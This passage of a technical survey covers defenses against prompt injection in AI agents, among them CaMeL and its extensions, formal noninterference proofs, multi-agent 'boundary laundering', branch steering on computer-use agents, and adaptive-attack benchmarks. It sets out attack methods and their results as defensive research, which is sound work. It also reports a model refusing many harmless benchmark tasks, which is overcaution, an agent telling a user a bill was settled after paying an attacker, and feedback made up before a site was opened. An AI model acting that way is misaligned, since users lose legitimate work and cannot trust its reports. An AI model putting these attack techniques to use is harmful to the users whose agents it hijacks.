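CaMeL can handle some tasks that depend on untrusted content. If the user says, "Add this email to my calendar if it is a meeting request", the privileged model can write the condition into the program in advance. The meeting's time and title would still come from a stranger, so a strict policy would refuse the entry or ask the user. Narisetty and colleagues regard such tasks as the deepest open problem for these defenses, because they end up depending on the user's approval.

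A request to "do whatever this email asks" is harder, because the steps are in the email. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* concludes that the dual-LLM pattern cannot solve tasks like this. Agents that operate a screen have a related problem, since their next click usually depends on what the last click displayed.

In the reruns by Garby and colleagues, the privileged model's plan bypassed this limit on a task that asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With the policies off, the privileged model wrote a loop that could call whichever tool the file named, and an attack succeeded once with each of the two language models. The program technically had control-flow integrity, because the loop and all its branches were in the plan. But the file's contents determined which branches ran, so the attacker had almost as much control as over an ordinary agent. The protection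 therefore depends on how much the plan leaves open, and a sufficiently open-ended request produces a plan that offers little protection.

### CaMeLoT: checking the whole plan

CaMeL's policies evaluate one tool call at a time, but Nikolaou and colleagues point out that some rules concern the whole run. For example, a company's security team might require its agent to resolve or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. An agent breaks this rule by stopping too early, when there is no call for a policy to check.

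CaMeL also detects policy violations late. Suppose the security team requires approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network, and the plan leaves out the approval. CaMeL blocks the disconnection only when the program reaches it, perhaps after a long and expensive analysis.

CaMeLoT adds a check between writing the plan and running it. It converts the program into a finite-state machine, which is a map of the points the program can reach and the possible moves between them. Each point has labels that show which tools the program has called and where their arguments came from. A model checker, software that searches such a map for violations, then tests rules written in temporal logic. In simplified form, the two rules are:

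- **AG**(disconnect → approved): on every path and at every point, the program disconnects a computer only if it has approval.
- **AG**(ticket open → **AF** ticket closed): whenever a ticket is open, every path from that point eventually closes it.

If the plan can break a rule, the model checker returns a path that does so. CaMeLoT describes this path in ordinary language, and the privileged model revises the plan, up to a set number of attempts. The agent has not called any tools yet, so there is nothing to undo.

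CaMeLoT's drawback is that it has no access to the actual values. In the meeting-notes program, the address comes from the quarantined model, the least trusted of CaMeLoT's four kinds of source. A rule that required a trusted recipient would reject the program even if nobody had tampered with the notes. Distinguishing Ben from a stranger requires the address itself, so Nikolaou and colleagues leave such checks to CaMeL at run time. CaMeLoT also assumes that a loop may repeat any number of times, which can make it reject safe plans.

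It can use a language model to derive further rules from the user's request. Ordinary code rejects rules that are malformed or name a tool that doesn't exist, but it can't check whether a well-formed rule expresses what the user meant. The model checker would enforce a mistaken rule as strictly as a correct one.

### Leaks through branches and refusals

A program can reveal private data without sending it, through what security researchers call a side channel. Tallam and Miller give the example of a loop that repeats a harmless web request n times, where n is a secret number. Anyone who can see the server's log can learn n by counting the requests. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two side channels in their own system, one involving an indirect dependency and the other error messages.

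Garby and colleagues found a leak in how CaMeL's interpreter tags values. In the earlier example, the agent emails a caterer only when the club has enough money. The program begins with a public note that says "funds are fine" and changes the note if the private bank balance is below £500. CaMeL tags the note as private only if the program changes it. If the balance is £500 or more, the note stays public and the agent may email the caterer. The email therefore reveals that the club has at least £500, although the interpreter treats the decision to send it as based on public information.

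A refusal can reveal information in the same way. If a policy blocks a call only when the balance is above some amount, anyone who learns of the refusal learns that the balance is above that amount. This leaks one bit, which many security systems tolerate. But CaMeL retries when a program fails, and the retry loop runs outside the interpreter that tracks tags. Each new attempt therefore starts without tags, even though the reason for it may depend on private data. Ten yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one number out of 1,024, so repeated attempts could reveal the whole balance.

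An outsider would have trouble exploiting either leak directly, because the privileged model writes the program without reading outsiders' text. CaMeL also censors the error messages it returns to the privileged model, though without a formal guarantee. The leaks matter most if the model happens to write a program that allows them, or if an attacker has influenced the user's request.

Tallam and Miller propose limiting how many times a loop can repeat, replacing errors with ordinary return values, and making sensitive operations take the same time whatever the data. They have not tested these changes on CaMeL. Randori avoids the problem with retries by revising its program on an artificial bank account until it works, and only then running it on real data.

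### What the formal proofs establish

In 2025, Tallam and Miller recommended a machine-checked proof for CaMeL. Garby and colleagues have since used the proof checker Lean to prove a security theorem for LLMbda, the small programming language in which they wrote Randori. The theorem covers every program in the language, including those a model writes while the agent is running, but it doesn't cover CaMeL's own Python interpreter.

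The property proved is a form of noninterference. If two runs differ only in their private data, an outside observer should see the same public results. Language models give varying answers, so the theorem compares the probabilities of the results. It also allows private data to affect whether a run finishes, and it counts a run stopped by a policy as unfinished.

This exception has a limit. Let μ and ν be the probabilities of the public results for two different values of the private data, and let *d*(μ) and *d*(ν) be the probabilities that each run does not finish. The statistical distance between the results, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap, satisfies

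Δ(μ, ν) ≤ (*d*(μ) + *d*(ν)) / 2.

If the policy stops 10 percent of runs with one balance and 30 percent with another, the distance is at most 0.2. If every run finishes, the distance is zero, and an observer can't learn anything about the balance from the results.

The same theorem, applied to trusted and untrusted data, shows that an attacker's text can't influence results labeled as trusted. Endorsing untrusted data deliberately weakens this protection. Garby and colleagues proved that endorsing a value can't leak private data to anyone the labels exclude, but they can't prove that the endorsed account number belongs to the right supplier. The guarantee also holds only if developers label every source correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool, and if all the data sources are inside the program. Real email and banking services are outside it.

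Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, argues that noninterference is too strict for many useful agents. For example, an assistant that answers meeting requests with its user's availability reveals private data by design. Dongol compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same checks but never follows instructions in untrusted text. The agent is "relatively secure" if, whenever an attacker can use an injection to tell two private values apart, some input would also let the attacker tell them apart through the reference agent.

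Dongol applied this definition to 25 small formal models of agents and checked the proofs in Isabelle/HOL, another proof checker. The dual-LLM agent without tags leaks, which confirms the gap that CaMeL's designers found. With CaMeL-style tags, it is secure no matter how the attacker corrupts the quarantined model's answers, although in this example it also refuses the honest reply. A tagged agent leaks again if its plan branches on a tagged answer, because the tags protect the values in a call but not the decision to make it.

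The secure result holds only if the attacker cannot see the agent's refused requests. A corrupted answer can depend on private data, so a request that contains the answer can reveal that data even if the monitor blocks the request. An error message or log that outsiders can read would be enough to leak the data.

A refusal can also leak information through timing. In another of Dongol's examples, a user approves the exact wording of a reply, and an injection makes the agent try to send a private value first. The monitor allows this only if the private value is identical to the approved reply. The attacker receives the same message either way, but it arrives one step earlier if the two match.

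Dongol's proofs rest on assumptions that several of the disclosed attacks violated. They assume that displaying an answer has no effect an attacker can observe, but EchoLeak sent data out by loading an image. They assume that outsiders can't write to a trusted source, so a calendar that accepts strangers' invitations, like the one in the PleaseFix attacks, can't be treated as trusted. They also assume that every tool call and every read of untrusted content passes through the monitor. The proofs don't apply to a search engine run by the attacker, since the search query could contain private data.

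Relative security covers only leaks, so it does not cover harms such as paying the wrong supplier. It can also be lenient. If an honest assistant tells strangers whether they have guessed a code correctly, an agent that reveals the whole code after an injection still counts as relatively secure, because for any two codes some guess would tell them apart. Dongol defines a stricter version for such cases, in which the reference agent's inputs cannot depend on the secret. A monitor that refuses everything would also pass, so Dongol notes that developers must test separately whether the agent can still do its job.

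### Use in products

CaMeL does not appear to be in production use. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos that cites research from April 2026, McKerchar reports that no production-grade implementation exists. McKerchar adds that no mainstream agent software had adopted CaMeL or the dual-LLM pattern, and names Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub's Copilot agent and Gemini CLI. Narisetty and colleagues mention a deployed form of FIDES but do not say who uses it.

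The most similar documented design is Chrome's User Alignment Critic, which Parker describes as partly inspired by CaMeL and the dual-LLM pattern. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) repeated the connection to CaMeL in August. But Chrome's planner reads web pages, whereas CaMeL's planner never reads untrusted content. Google instead keeps web content away from the critic and the gating functions, which check the planner's proposals.

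This lets Chrome's agent choose its next step based on what a page displays. Browsing requires this, and CaMeL's fixed program makes it difficult. But Chrome gives up control-flow integrity and depends on those checks to stop a misled planner. Berschadski writes that the critic vetoes a hijacked agent's actions "instantly" but doesn't say how often it fails to veto one.

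## CaMeL with several agents and with screen control

CaMeL was designed for a single agent that takes requests from a trusted user and calls tools with predictable outputs. Many newer systems don't fit that description, either because their agents call other agents or because they operate a screen that they seem to need to look at before each step. In 2026, researchers extended CaMeL to both kinds of system and found attacks on both that succeed without breaking any single agent's guarantee.

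### When one agent's data becomes another's instruction

Developers often divide work among specialized agents. An orchestrator takes the user's request and calls the other agents as tools, and each of them treats the orchestrator as its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues built such a system with three agents, each running CaMeL, and asked it to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all job applicants. The orchestrator gets the records from a database agent, has its quarantined model summarize them, and asks a notification agent to send the summary.

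The researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' data to an outside address. Neither the database agent nor the orchestrator passed the records to its planner, so the attack didn't change either agent's plan. But the orchestrator put the summary into the sentence it sent to the notification agent. The notification agent's planner treated the whole sentence, including the planted instruction, as its user's request and added the email to its plan.

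Each agent kept its control-flow integrity, because it took only steps that its own planner had derived from its own user's request, but the system as a whole did not, because text from the database had added a step. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". The same weakness arises when a person pastes a stranger's email into a request, but here an agent does the pasting and the person never sees it.

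They also prove that the problem is general. In any system of two or more agents where one has a tool that returns untrusted data, some user request will cause an agent to plan from that data. If the agent with the tool can call another agent, the request leads it to include the tool's result in its instructions to that agent. If it can only be called, the request leads its caller to include the result in a second call. The proof assumes that agents can use one tool's result in a call to another, which is hard to dispute, since most multi-agent systems exist to do this. It shows that a vulnerable request exists, but not how often users make one. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2026) makes the broader claim that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system.

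Protecting each agent separately still stops some attacks. In OMNI-Leak, planted text in public data causes a database agent to query a private database. This attack failed in all five trials with CaMeL because it required the database agent to change its plan after reading the text.

The Hacker News (2025) reported in November that agents in ServiceNow's Now Assist, a commercial workplace AI platform, could discover and recruit one another under the default settings. A researcher at the security company AppOmni got a seemingly harmless agent to recruit more powerful ones for a malicious task. An attacker could use this method to copy company data or change records. AppOmni's research chief, Aaron Costello, said the recruitment was expected behavior under those settings, not a bug. AppOmni recommends supervising the agents and keeping their duties separate.

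### Separate channels for instructions and data

Peters-Gill and colleagues' fix, multi-CaMeL, changes how one agent calls another. The caller sends instructions in a message and data in separate named variables. The called agent's planner reads the message but not the contents of the variables, which its program fetches only when it runs.

The interpreter enforces this by refusing any message that depends on a tool's output. It also keeps each variable's tags when the variable passes to another agent, so the receiving agent can still apply policies based on where the data came from. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends similar tagging for agents that work across organizations, partly to help trace the source of a compromise.

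In the job-applicant example, the message would ask the notification agent to send Julie the summary and would pass the summary as a variable. The agent would then plan one Slack message and no email. The summary might still contain the planted text, which could mislead Julie.

To test the repair, the researchers adapted AgentDojo into MultiAgentDojo, which divides each environment's tools among two to four agents under an orchestrator. They ran 949 attack cases per model in each setup and measured utility on 97 legitimate tasks without attacks.

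| Model | Attack success, no CaMeL | Each agent protected separately | Multi-CaMeL | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | Each agent protected separately | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
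| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |
| Mean attack success | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% | | | |

Protecting each agent separately accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks. The remaining 0.2 percent is about nine successful attacks in 4,745 runs, all of them boundary laundering. Multi-CaMeL stopped these, as expected from its design, but nine cases are little evidence of how common boundary laundering would be if attackers aimed for it.

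The researchers call the further reduction in completed tasks under multi-CaMeL modest. That description fits Fable 5, but GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost more than a third of the tasks they had completed with separately protected agents. They were also the only models on which any of the nine attacks had succeeded. Fable 5's figures are low partly because it refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because it identified the benchmark as a security test. Of the 45 tasks that drew no refusals, it completed 91.1 percent without CaMeL and 84.4 percent with either form of protection.

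On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, multi-CaMeL scored only 3.2 percentage points lower on average than separate protection. Stronger models tended to lose fewer points overall, though not consistently. GPT-5.5's score fell from 87.5 percent without CaMeL to 79.5 percent with multi-CaMeL, while Fable 5's fell from 88.4 to 67.9 percent.

Most of the lost tasks needed a step that became clear only after an agent saw a result. In others, an agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for something similar. The caller sometimes continued without detecting the substitution because it had already written its program.

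The same problem can go unnoticed when a task is completed. In one run that the researchers present as a success, the user asked for feedback for two people based on their websites. The attack failed, but the feedback was invented, because the orchestrator's planner wrote praise for one site's "clean design" into its program before any agent had opened the site.

The experiments used no data-flow policies, the rules that check where a tool's arguments came from and who may receive them. Peters-Gill and colleagues reasoned that a failure of control flow was enough to make their point and that any choice of policies would be arbitrary. Planted text achieved the benchmark's attack goals 0.0 percent of the time, but most of those goals need an extra step. Without such policies, an attacker might still be able to change a recipient or an amount within a planned step. Multi-CaMeL preserves the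 tags that the policies need, but nobody has tested it with them.

The tags also matter more with several agents than with one. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter can miss a dependency when a program skips a branch. In a single agent, that gap can defeat a policy but cannot change the plan. Multi-CaMeL uses the same tracking to keep untrusted data out of messages, so a missed dependency could let an attacker's text reach the next planner, as its researchers acknowledge. Their guarantee also covers only systems in which each agent has one caller, which excludes agents that share a memory or message one another freely.

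### Planning before seeing the screen

An agent that operates a computer usually takes a screenshot, decides where to click, and takes another screenshot to see what happened. CaMeL's planner can't look at screenshots, because any of them might contain an attacker's text, so it would have to write the whole plan without knowing which windows are open or where any button is. Screen contents are also much less predictable than the output of AgentDojo's tools, which return data in known formats.

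Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) observed that although the number of possible screens is practically unlimited, usually only a few possibilities matter at any one step. Suppose a user asks for this month's weather forecast for Manchester. The browser is either open or closed. If it is open, it may already be showing a weather site, and a cookie notice may be in the way. The planner can write a branch for each possibility in advance.

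Their system, CaMeL-NOVA, builds each branch from three steps:

- **Observe:** a quarantined vision model describes the screen.
- **Verify:** another quarantined call compares the description with a prediction in the plan, such as "a cookie notice is visible", and returns a verdict. The interpreter uses the verdict to choose a branch.
- **Act:** the vision model finds the coordinates of the button named in the plan, and the interpreter clicks there.

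The resulting plans average 213 lines of code, 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines, five calls and four branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. About half of the steps are fallbacks that don't run. The system solved 35 of 60 tasks within three attempts with the new method, compared with 11 when it had general instructions and no verification step.

### What "up to 57 percent" means

Foerster and colleagues report that their design retains "up to 57%" of the performance of frontier models. The figure comes from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting. Without protection, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109 of the 339 tasks that the benchmark can score automatically. With CaMeL-NOVA and Claude as the vision model, the system solved 62 of those 109, or 57 percent.

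But the unprotected agent had one attempt at each task, while the protected one had up to five and received credit if any of them worked. On its first attempt, the protected agent solved 31 of the 109 tasks, or 28 percent. The higher figure, from up to five attempts, assumes something can reliably pick out the successful one, as the researchers acknowledge. The unprotected agent was also limited to 15 steps, which held its overall score to 37.7 percent, compared with a published 58.1 percent with 50 steps.

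The claim that CaMeL-NOVA improves a smaller model by up to 19 percent has a similar weakness, because it compares three protected attempts with one unprotected attempt. On first attempts alone, the smaller model solved 51 of the 339 tasks with protection and 60 without it. The results show that planning blind is possible, which was in doubt, but that it considerably reduces reliability.

The researchers also adapted FIDES, which lets the planner choose one step at a time. It solved about as many tasks but used 29.6 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, while CaMeL-NOVA used 1.88 times as many. They also had to let the FIDES planner see yes-or-no answers about the screen, which weakens the planner's isolation.

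### Steering between planned branches

Text on a web page can't add a step to a CaMeL-NOVA plan, but the plan depends on the vision model's output. If an attacker can falsify that output, the interpreter may take a branch that the planner wrote for a different situation. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their demonstrations, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan included a legitimate step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site.

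CaMeL usually guards against misleading data by applying a policy to the tool call. This works for a tool that sends email, because the policy can check the recipient, but not for a click, because a screen position alone doesn't show whether the click will open a menu or confirm a payment.

The researchers instead tried to detect false observations. One check compared the vision model's answer with the page's underlying structure, and a stronger version added an independent model that examined the screenshot. The first check caught one form of the fake notice in six of ten runs and raised false alarms on four of 17 harmless tasks. The stronger version was tested on a different form, which it caught in five of ten runs, with false alarms on three of the 17 tasks. A second attack, using a specially altered image, got past even the stronger check.

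The plan still limits what an attacker can gain, because the attacker can't trigger any action missing from it. A single false observation can be enough to send the agent to the wrong site or make the task fail. To redirect a bank transfer, the attacker would need a user who had asked for one, and would have to falsify at least two observations consistently. To steal data, the attacker would need a plan that already included reading something and sending something.

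### Limits for each branch

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) measured the weakness with the STEER-Bench benchmark. Of 74 attacks, 67 succeeded against an ordinary agent and 65 against CaMeL-NOVA, so separating the planner made almost no difference. Most of the attacks were designed to stay within the plan, but a small group was meant to add actions from outside it, and 89 percent of those succeeded against CaMeL-NOVA. Either planned steps could produce the harmful outcomes after all, or the separation was less complete in practice than in theory.

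Their remedy, COBRA, checks the request a click sends rather than the click itself. When an agent clicks a "pay" button on a website, the browser's request names a site and an operation and often includes values such as an amount. Before the agent sees the screen, COBRA's planner sets limits on all three for every branch of its plan. If the active branch permits a payment of $40 and the outgoing request contains $80, COBRA blocks the request. It applies the same limits to MCP tool calls.

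COBRA stopped all 199 attacks in the full benchmark and wrongly blocked legitimate actions in four of 138 harmless runs. The team that built COBRA designed each group of attacks around one of its protections, so an outside benchmark, WASP, is more informative. When COBRA knew only which sites the task allowed, it blocked five WASP attacks that involved another site, but all 14 that misused a permitted site succeeded. Chrome's site limits have the same gap. COBRA blocked all 19 when it was given a description of each site's operations. It could not stop two further attacks, because they depended on the meaning of text that the agent was allowed to post.

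Websites rarely publish such descriptions. The researchers built a tool that drafts them by exploring a site, and its drafts covered every operation needed for 18 of 25 tasks. Someone would still have to review each draft and update it when the site changed.

COBRA doesn't check whether an observation is true. If a shop's checkout request lists only item numbers, COBRA has to read the total from the screen, where an advertisement could display a false price. It also can't inspect a desktop program that writes straight to the disk. A model writes the limits. In 30 cases the researchers checked by hand, it got 28 right, made one too strict, and left one loose enough to permit something the user had not authorized.

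COBRA's restrictions also reduce a capable model's success rate by more than the harmless STEER-Bench runs suggest. On 361 computer tasks, with up to five attempts at each, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 184 as an ordinary agent and 140 when it filled both roles in COBRA.

### Where the guarantee begins and ends

CaMeL's guarantee begins with the text that a planner accepts as its instructions. For one agent, that text is the user's request. When agents call each other, every call creates a new request, and the guarantee doesn't cover how the caller wrote it. Multi-CaMeL keeps tool results out of these requests so that they all derive from the original user.

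In both multi-CaMeL and CaMeL-NOVA, the guarantee covers only the list of possible steps, not which of them the agent takes or what values it uses. For example, if an orchestrator has two prepared messages for another agent, an attacker's data can still determine which one it sends.

Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that multi-CaMeL doesn't meet the stronger standard of noninterference, which would keep untrusted data from influencing even the choice between planned steps. An agent that operates a screen could hardly meet that standard and remain useful, because even closing a cookie notice only when one appears lets the page influence what the agent does. Dongol's more permissive definition doesn't cover systems of several agents.

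The remaining task is to make sure that no planned branch can do serious damage. The plan exists before the agent reads anything untrusted, so a person or a program can inspect it first. That is realistic for a plan with five tool calls, but few users would read 213 lines with 40 branches to get a weather forecast. It is therefore safer to run the agent from an account that can do little harm on any branch.

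## Tests in which the attacker adapts to the defense

The COBRA paper tested CaMeL-NOVA with attacks written to exploit the way it chooses between branches, and most of them worked. Other defenses have usually faced an easier test, with attacks written before the defense existed. A defense can do well on such a test by recognizing the benchmark's usual wording, which a real attacker would change.

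According to Ma and colleagues, computer vision researchers had already seen many defenses against doctored images withstand fixed attacks but fail once somebody adapted the attacks to them. In a later study, researchers broke thirteen more defenses, even though the designers had tried adaptive attacks themselves.

### Twelve defenses against stronger attackers

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve existing language-model defenses with attacks adapted to each defense. Most aim to stop prompt injection, but two mainly target jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its developer's rules.

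Nasr and colleagues assumed, as security researchers normally do, that an attacker knows how a defense works and has plenty of computing power. For each defense, they chose the automated attack that looked most likely to succeed. They also held an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to get past several of the defenses.

| Type | Defense | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
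| Prompting | Spotlighting | Above 95% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Prompting | RPO (jailbreaks) | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers (jailbreaks) | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Every case tested |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Above 90% each |
| Filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Secret check | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
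| Secret check | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

Spotlighting marks text so that the model can tell which parts to trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded against these two defenses in as few as 1 percent of cases. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, rose from 2 percent with static attacks to 96 percent with adaptive ones.

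Data Sentinel and MELON each rely on a test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats a failure as a sign of injection. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, then looks for tool calls that appear in both runs. Secrecy gave MELON little protection, since the attack on it succeeded in 76 percent of cases even when the attacker didn't know the design.

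These percentages show whether a well-equipped attacker can eventually break a defense, not how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. They also can't be used to rank the defenses, because Nasr and colleagues followed each defense's original test, and those tests differed.

On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69 percent, while the human competitors as a group succeeded in all of them. The competitors produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. They had an advantage because there were hundreds of them, but a popular email assistant may also have hundreds of people trying to fool it.

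Combining several filters did not solve the problem, but Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

### None of the twelve limited permissions

These defenses change the prompt, train the model or try to detect an attack, but none restricts what the agent can do. MELON comes closest because it examines tool calls, but it uses them only as evidence that the agent has read an injection. Ma and colleagues confirm that the study included none of the defenses they call system-level, which constrain the agent's actions.

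The study therefore provides little evidence about Progent, FIDES or CaMeL. It strongly supports the assumption behind those designs, that an attacker can get a model to attempt the wrong tool call.

### AutoDojo's test of ten defenses

Four of the ten defenses that Ma and colleagues included in AutoDojo are system-level defenses that restrict the agent's tool calls: Progent, CaMeL, ROPE and DRIFT. In DRIFT, a language model drafts the expected series of tool calls from the user's request. A model then checks whether each action fits that plan and whether the text the agent reads conflicts with the request.

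AutoDojo's attacker is much weaker than the one Nasr and colleagues assumed. It can plant text where the agent will read it and can count how many attacks succeed, but it doesn't know which defense is running or what the user has asked for. It has six rounds to improve each attack.

The main test used 389 attack cases from AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel environments. Ma and colleagues left out the office workspace because the agents in early runs completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in more than half of the cases there. The table gives their results for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and for the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The utility figures come from runs without an attack.

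| Defense | Type | Utility, GPT-4o-mini | Static attack | Adaptive attack | Utility, DeepSeek | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% | 89.5% | 22.6% | 16.5% |
| Reminder | Prompt | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% | 89.5% | 4.9% | 5.9% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% | 75.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% | 89.5% | 21.3% | 16.5% |
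| PIGuard | Filter | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% | 45.6% | 0.0% | 10.5% |
| ProtectAI | Filter | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% | 4.6% | 7.2% |
| DataFilter | Filter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% | 91.2% | 2.3% | 14.7% |
| Progent | Tool calls | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% | 78.9% | 2.8% | 4.6% |
| DRIFT | Tool calls | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 59.6% | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| CaMeL | Tool calls | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 38.6% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
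| ROPE | Tool calls | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% | 73.7% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The adaptive attack success rate is sometimes lower than the static one because AutoDojo must generate a new attack each time and can't reuse an old one that works. A real attacker would use whichever did better, so the higher of the two rates is the better estimate of the attacker's success, though it is still a minimum.

The filters lost the most effectiveness when the attacker adapted. PIGuard also removed harmless text that the agent needed, so the agent failed between a third and a half of the tasks it could otherwise complete.

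PIGuard's failure rate has been zero, 28 percent and 71 percent in different tests, depending mainly on how hard the attacker tried. When Ma and colleagues doubled their attacker's rounds to twelve, its success against PIGuard rose only to 30.8 percent. When they gave it PIGuard's internal scores and the reasons for each failure, its success fell to 23.4 percent, because it concentrated on passing the filter and wrote text that was less effective at steering the agent. The higher rate that Nasr and colleagues found may therefore be due more to a longer search and different test conditions than to inside knowledge.

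Under adaptive attack, DRIFT's failure rate on GPT-4o-mini rose from 2.6 to 6.4 percent, or from about 10 cases to 25. Ma and colleagues suggest that adaptive attacks work better against defenses that consult a language model while the agent runs. DRIFT's check for conflicting text is in effect another filter, which an attacker can learn to pass.

Progent also uses a model during the run to update its rules. The results for Progent and DRIFT probably understate the risk because Ma and colleagues, to save money, developed the attacks against a cheaper helper model than the one in the final test. They ran each test only once, so small differences between defenses mean little.

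CaMeL was the most effective defense overall. No attack succeeded against it in banking or Slack on any of the five models. The few successful attacks were all in the travel environment. Some of the attacker's goals there require only a misleading hotel recommendation, so these attacks may fall outside what CaMeL tries to prevent.

CaMeL also reduced utility the most on four of the five models. With GPT-4o-mini, it completed 26.3 percent of the tasks, compared with 66.7 percent for the undefended agent. The exception was GPT-5.4-mini, where CaMeL completed 52.6 percent and PIGuard completed fewer. CaMeL requires the model to write a correct program before seeing any data, so CaMeL's usefulness depends heavily on the model's ability.

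Progent and ROPE offered a better balance on this benchmark. ROPE's good result deserves some caution because some of its designers also worked on AutoDojo, though they reported nearly as good results for Progent.

### Requests that leave the action open

A filter works less well when the user leaves more to outside text. With the PIGuard filter on GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks succeeded in 17.3 percent of cases when the user had specified everything, 31.1 percent when a document supplied the details, and 54.2 percent when the document determined the action.

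A filter checks for text that resembles an instruction from an attacker. If a gardening club's treasurer asks an agent to do everything on a shared to-do list, the list is supposed to contain instructions. An attacker can add an item that looks like all the others, leaving the filter and the agent no obvious basis for rejecting it.

A milder version of this happens when the user asks the agent to pay a bill. In one AutoDojo run, PIGuard removed nearly all of a static attack from a bill, leaving the agent with nothing to pay. The adaptive attack looked like an ordinary invoice, so PIGuard did not remove it. The agent paid the attacker and told the user the bill was settled.

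The evidence for the most open requests is thin because AgentDojo has only four such tasks, which produce 24 attack cases. Ma and colleagues found the same pattern in two of AgentDyn's three environments. In the third, which covers everyday errands, attacks on an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded more than 66 percent of the time, however precise the request was. Judging by the agent's logs, this seems to be because it followed much the same procedure for every kind of request, and so was equally exposed to planted text.

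Defenses that restrict tool calls mostly avoided this problem. For many open requests, Progent and DRIFT allow only tools that read data, so a planted instruction to make a payment fails however it is worded. Progent did less well with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where 5 of the 24 adaptive attacks on open requests succeeded. An agent limited to reading also can't make a payment that really is on the user's to-do list.

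*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) excludes from its tests cases in which the user lets untrusted text fully determine the harmful action, as well as attacks that only change what the agent says. Its defense reruns each step with the outside text reworded to sound less like a command, and blocks a tool call if the agent no longer proposes an equivalent call.

An adaptive attack modeled on the work of Nasr and colleagues succeeded against AttriGuard in 6.6 percent of cases on Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5 to 82.0 percent for the other defenses tested. This is a good result for a design that still lets the agent read everything. But it doesn't cover the to-do list, and He and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof of robustness.

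### Attacks that use only permitted actions

An attacker who knew that an agent ran Progent or CaMeL would have little reason to ask for a forbidden tool and would do better to misuse an allowed one, for example by changing the account number in a payment the user wanted. He and colleagues describe such attacks as generally harder to stop, because removing tools doesn't help when the attacker needs the same ones as the user.

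AutoDojo can pursue goals like this, but its goals come from existing benchmarks, and many of them require an extra tool call. A defense can block every attack that needs an extra call even if it checks the arguments of tool calls poorly.

In the banking tests on GPT-4o-mini, static attacks succeeded against Progent in 8.3 percent of cases and adaptive attacks in 10.4 percent. None succeeded against CaMeL or ROPE, as one would expect, because they check where an account number came from and Progent doesn't.

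Attacks aimed at permitted actions have succeeded much more often, as in the tests of CaMeL-NOVA and of COBRA with site limits alone. Those systems operate a screen, which gives policies less to check than an ordinary tool call does, so the success rates probably don't carry over to CaMeL itself. But they suggest that the low rates in AutoDojo depend partly on the attackers' goals.

Nobody appears to have tested Progent, ROPE or CaMeL in anything like the competition that Nasr and colleagues held. LaunchSafe tried a single adaptive attack on Progent, and AutoDojo used six rounds. A few hundred people who knew the rules in full might find weaknesses that both tests missed, most likely in how a model writes the rules or in what an allowed tool can do.

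### Defenses that stop the work as well

*AgentDyn* (2026) concentrates on whether defenses leave an agent usable. Its 60 tasks involve GitHub, shopping and everyday errands, and they are more open-ended than AgentDojo's. The benchmark's designers acknowledge that their built-in attacks are weak against the latest models. Ma and colleagues therefore ran AutoDojo on the same tasks, with these results for GPT-4o-mini:

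| Defense | Tasks completed without attack | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 51.1% | 59.1% |
| PIGuard | 25.0% | 6.6% | 14.8% |
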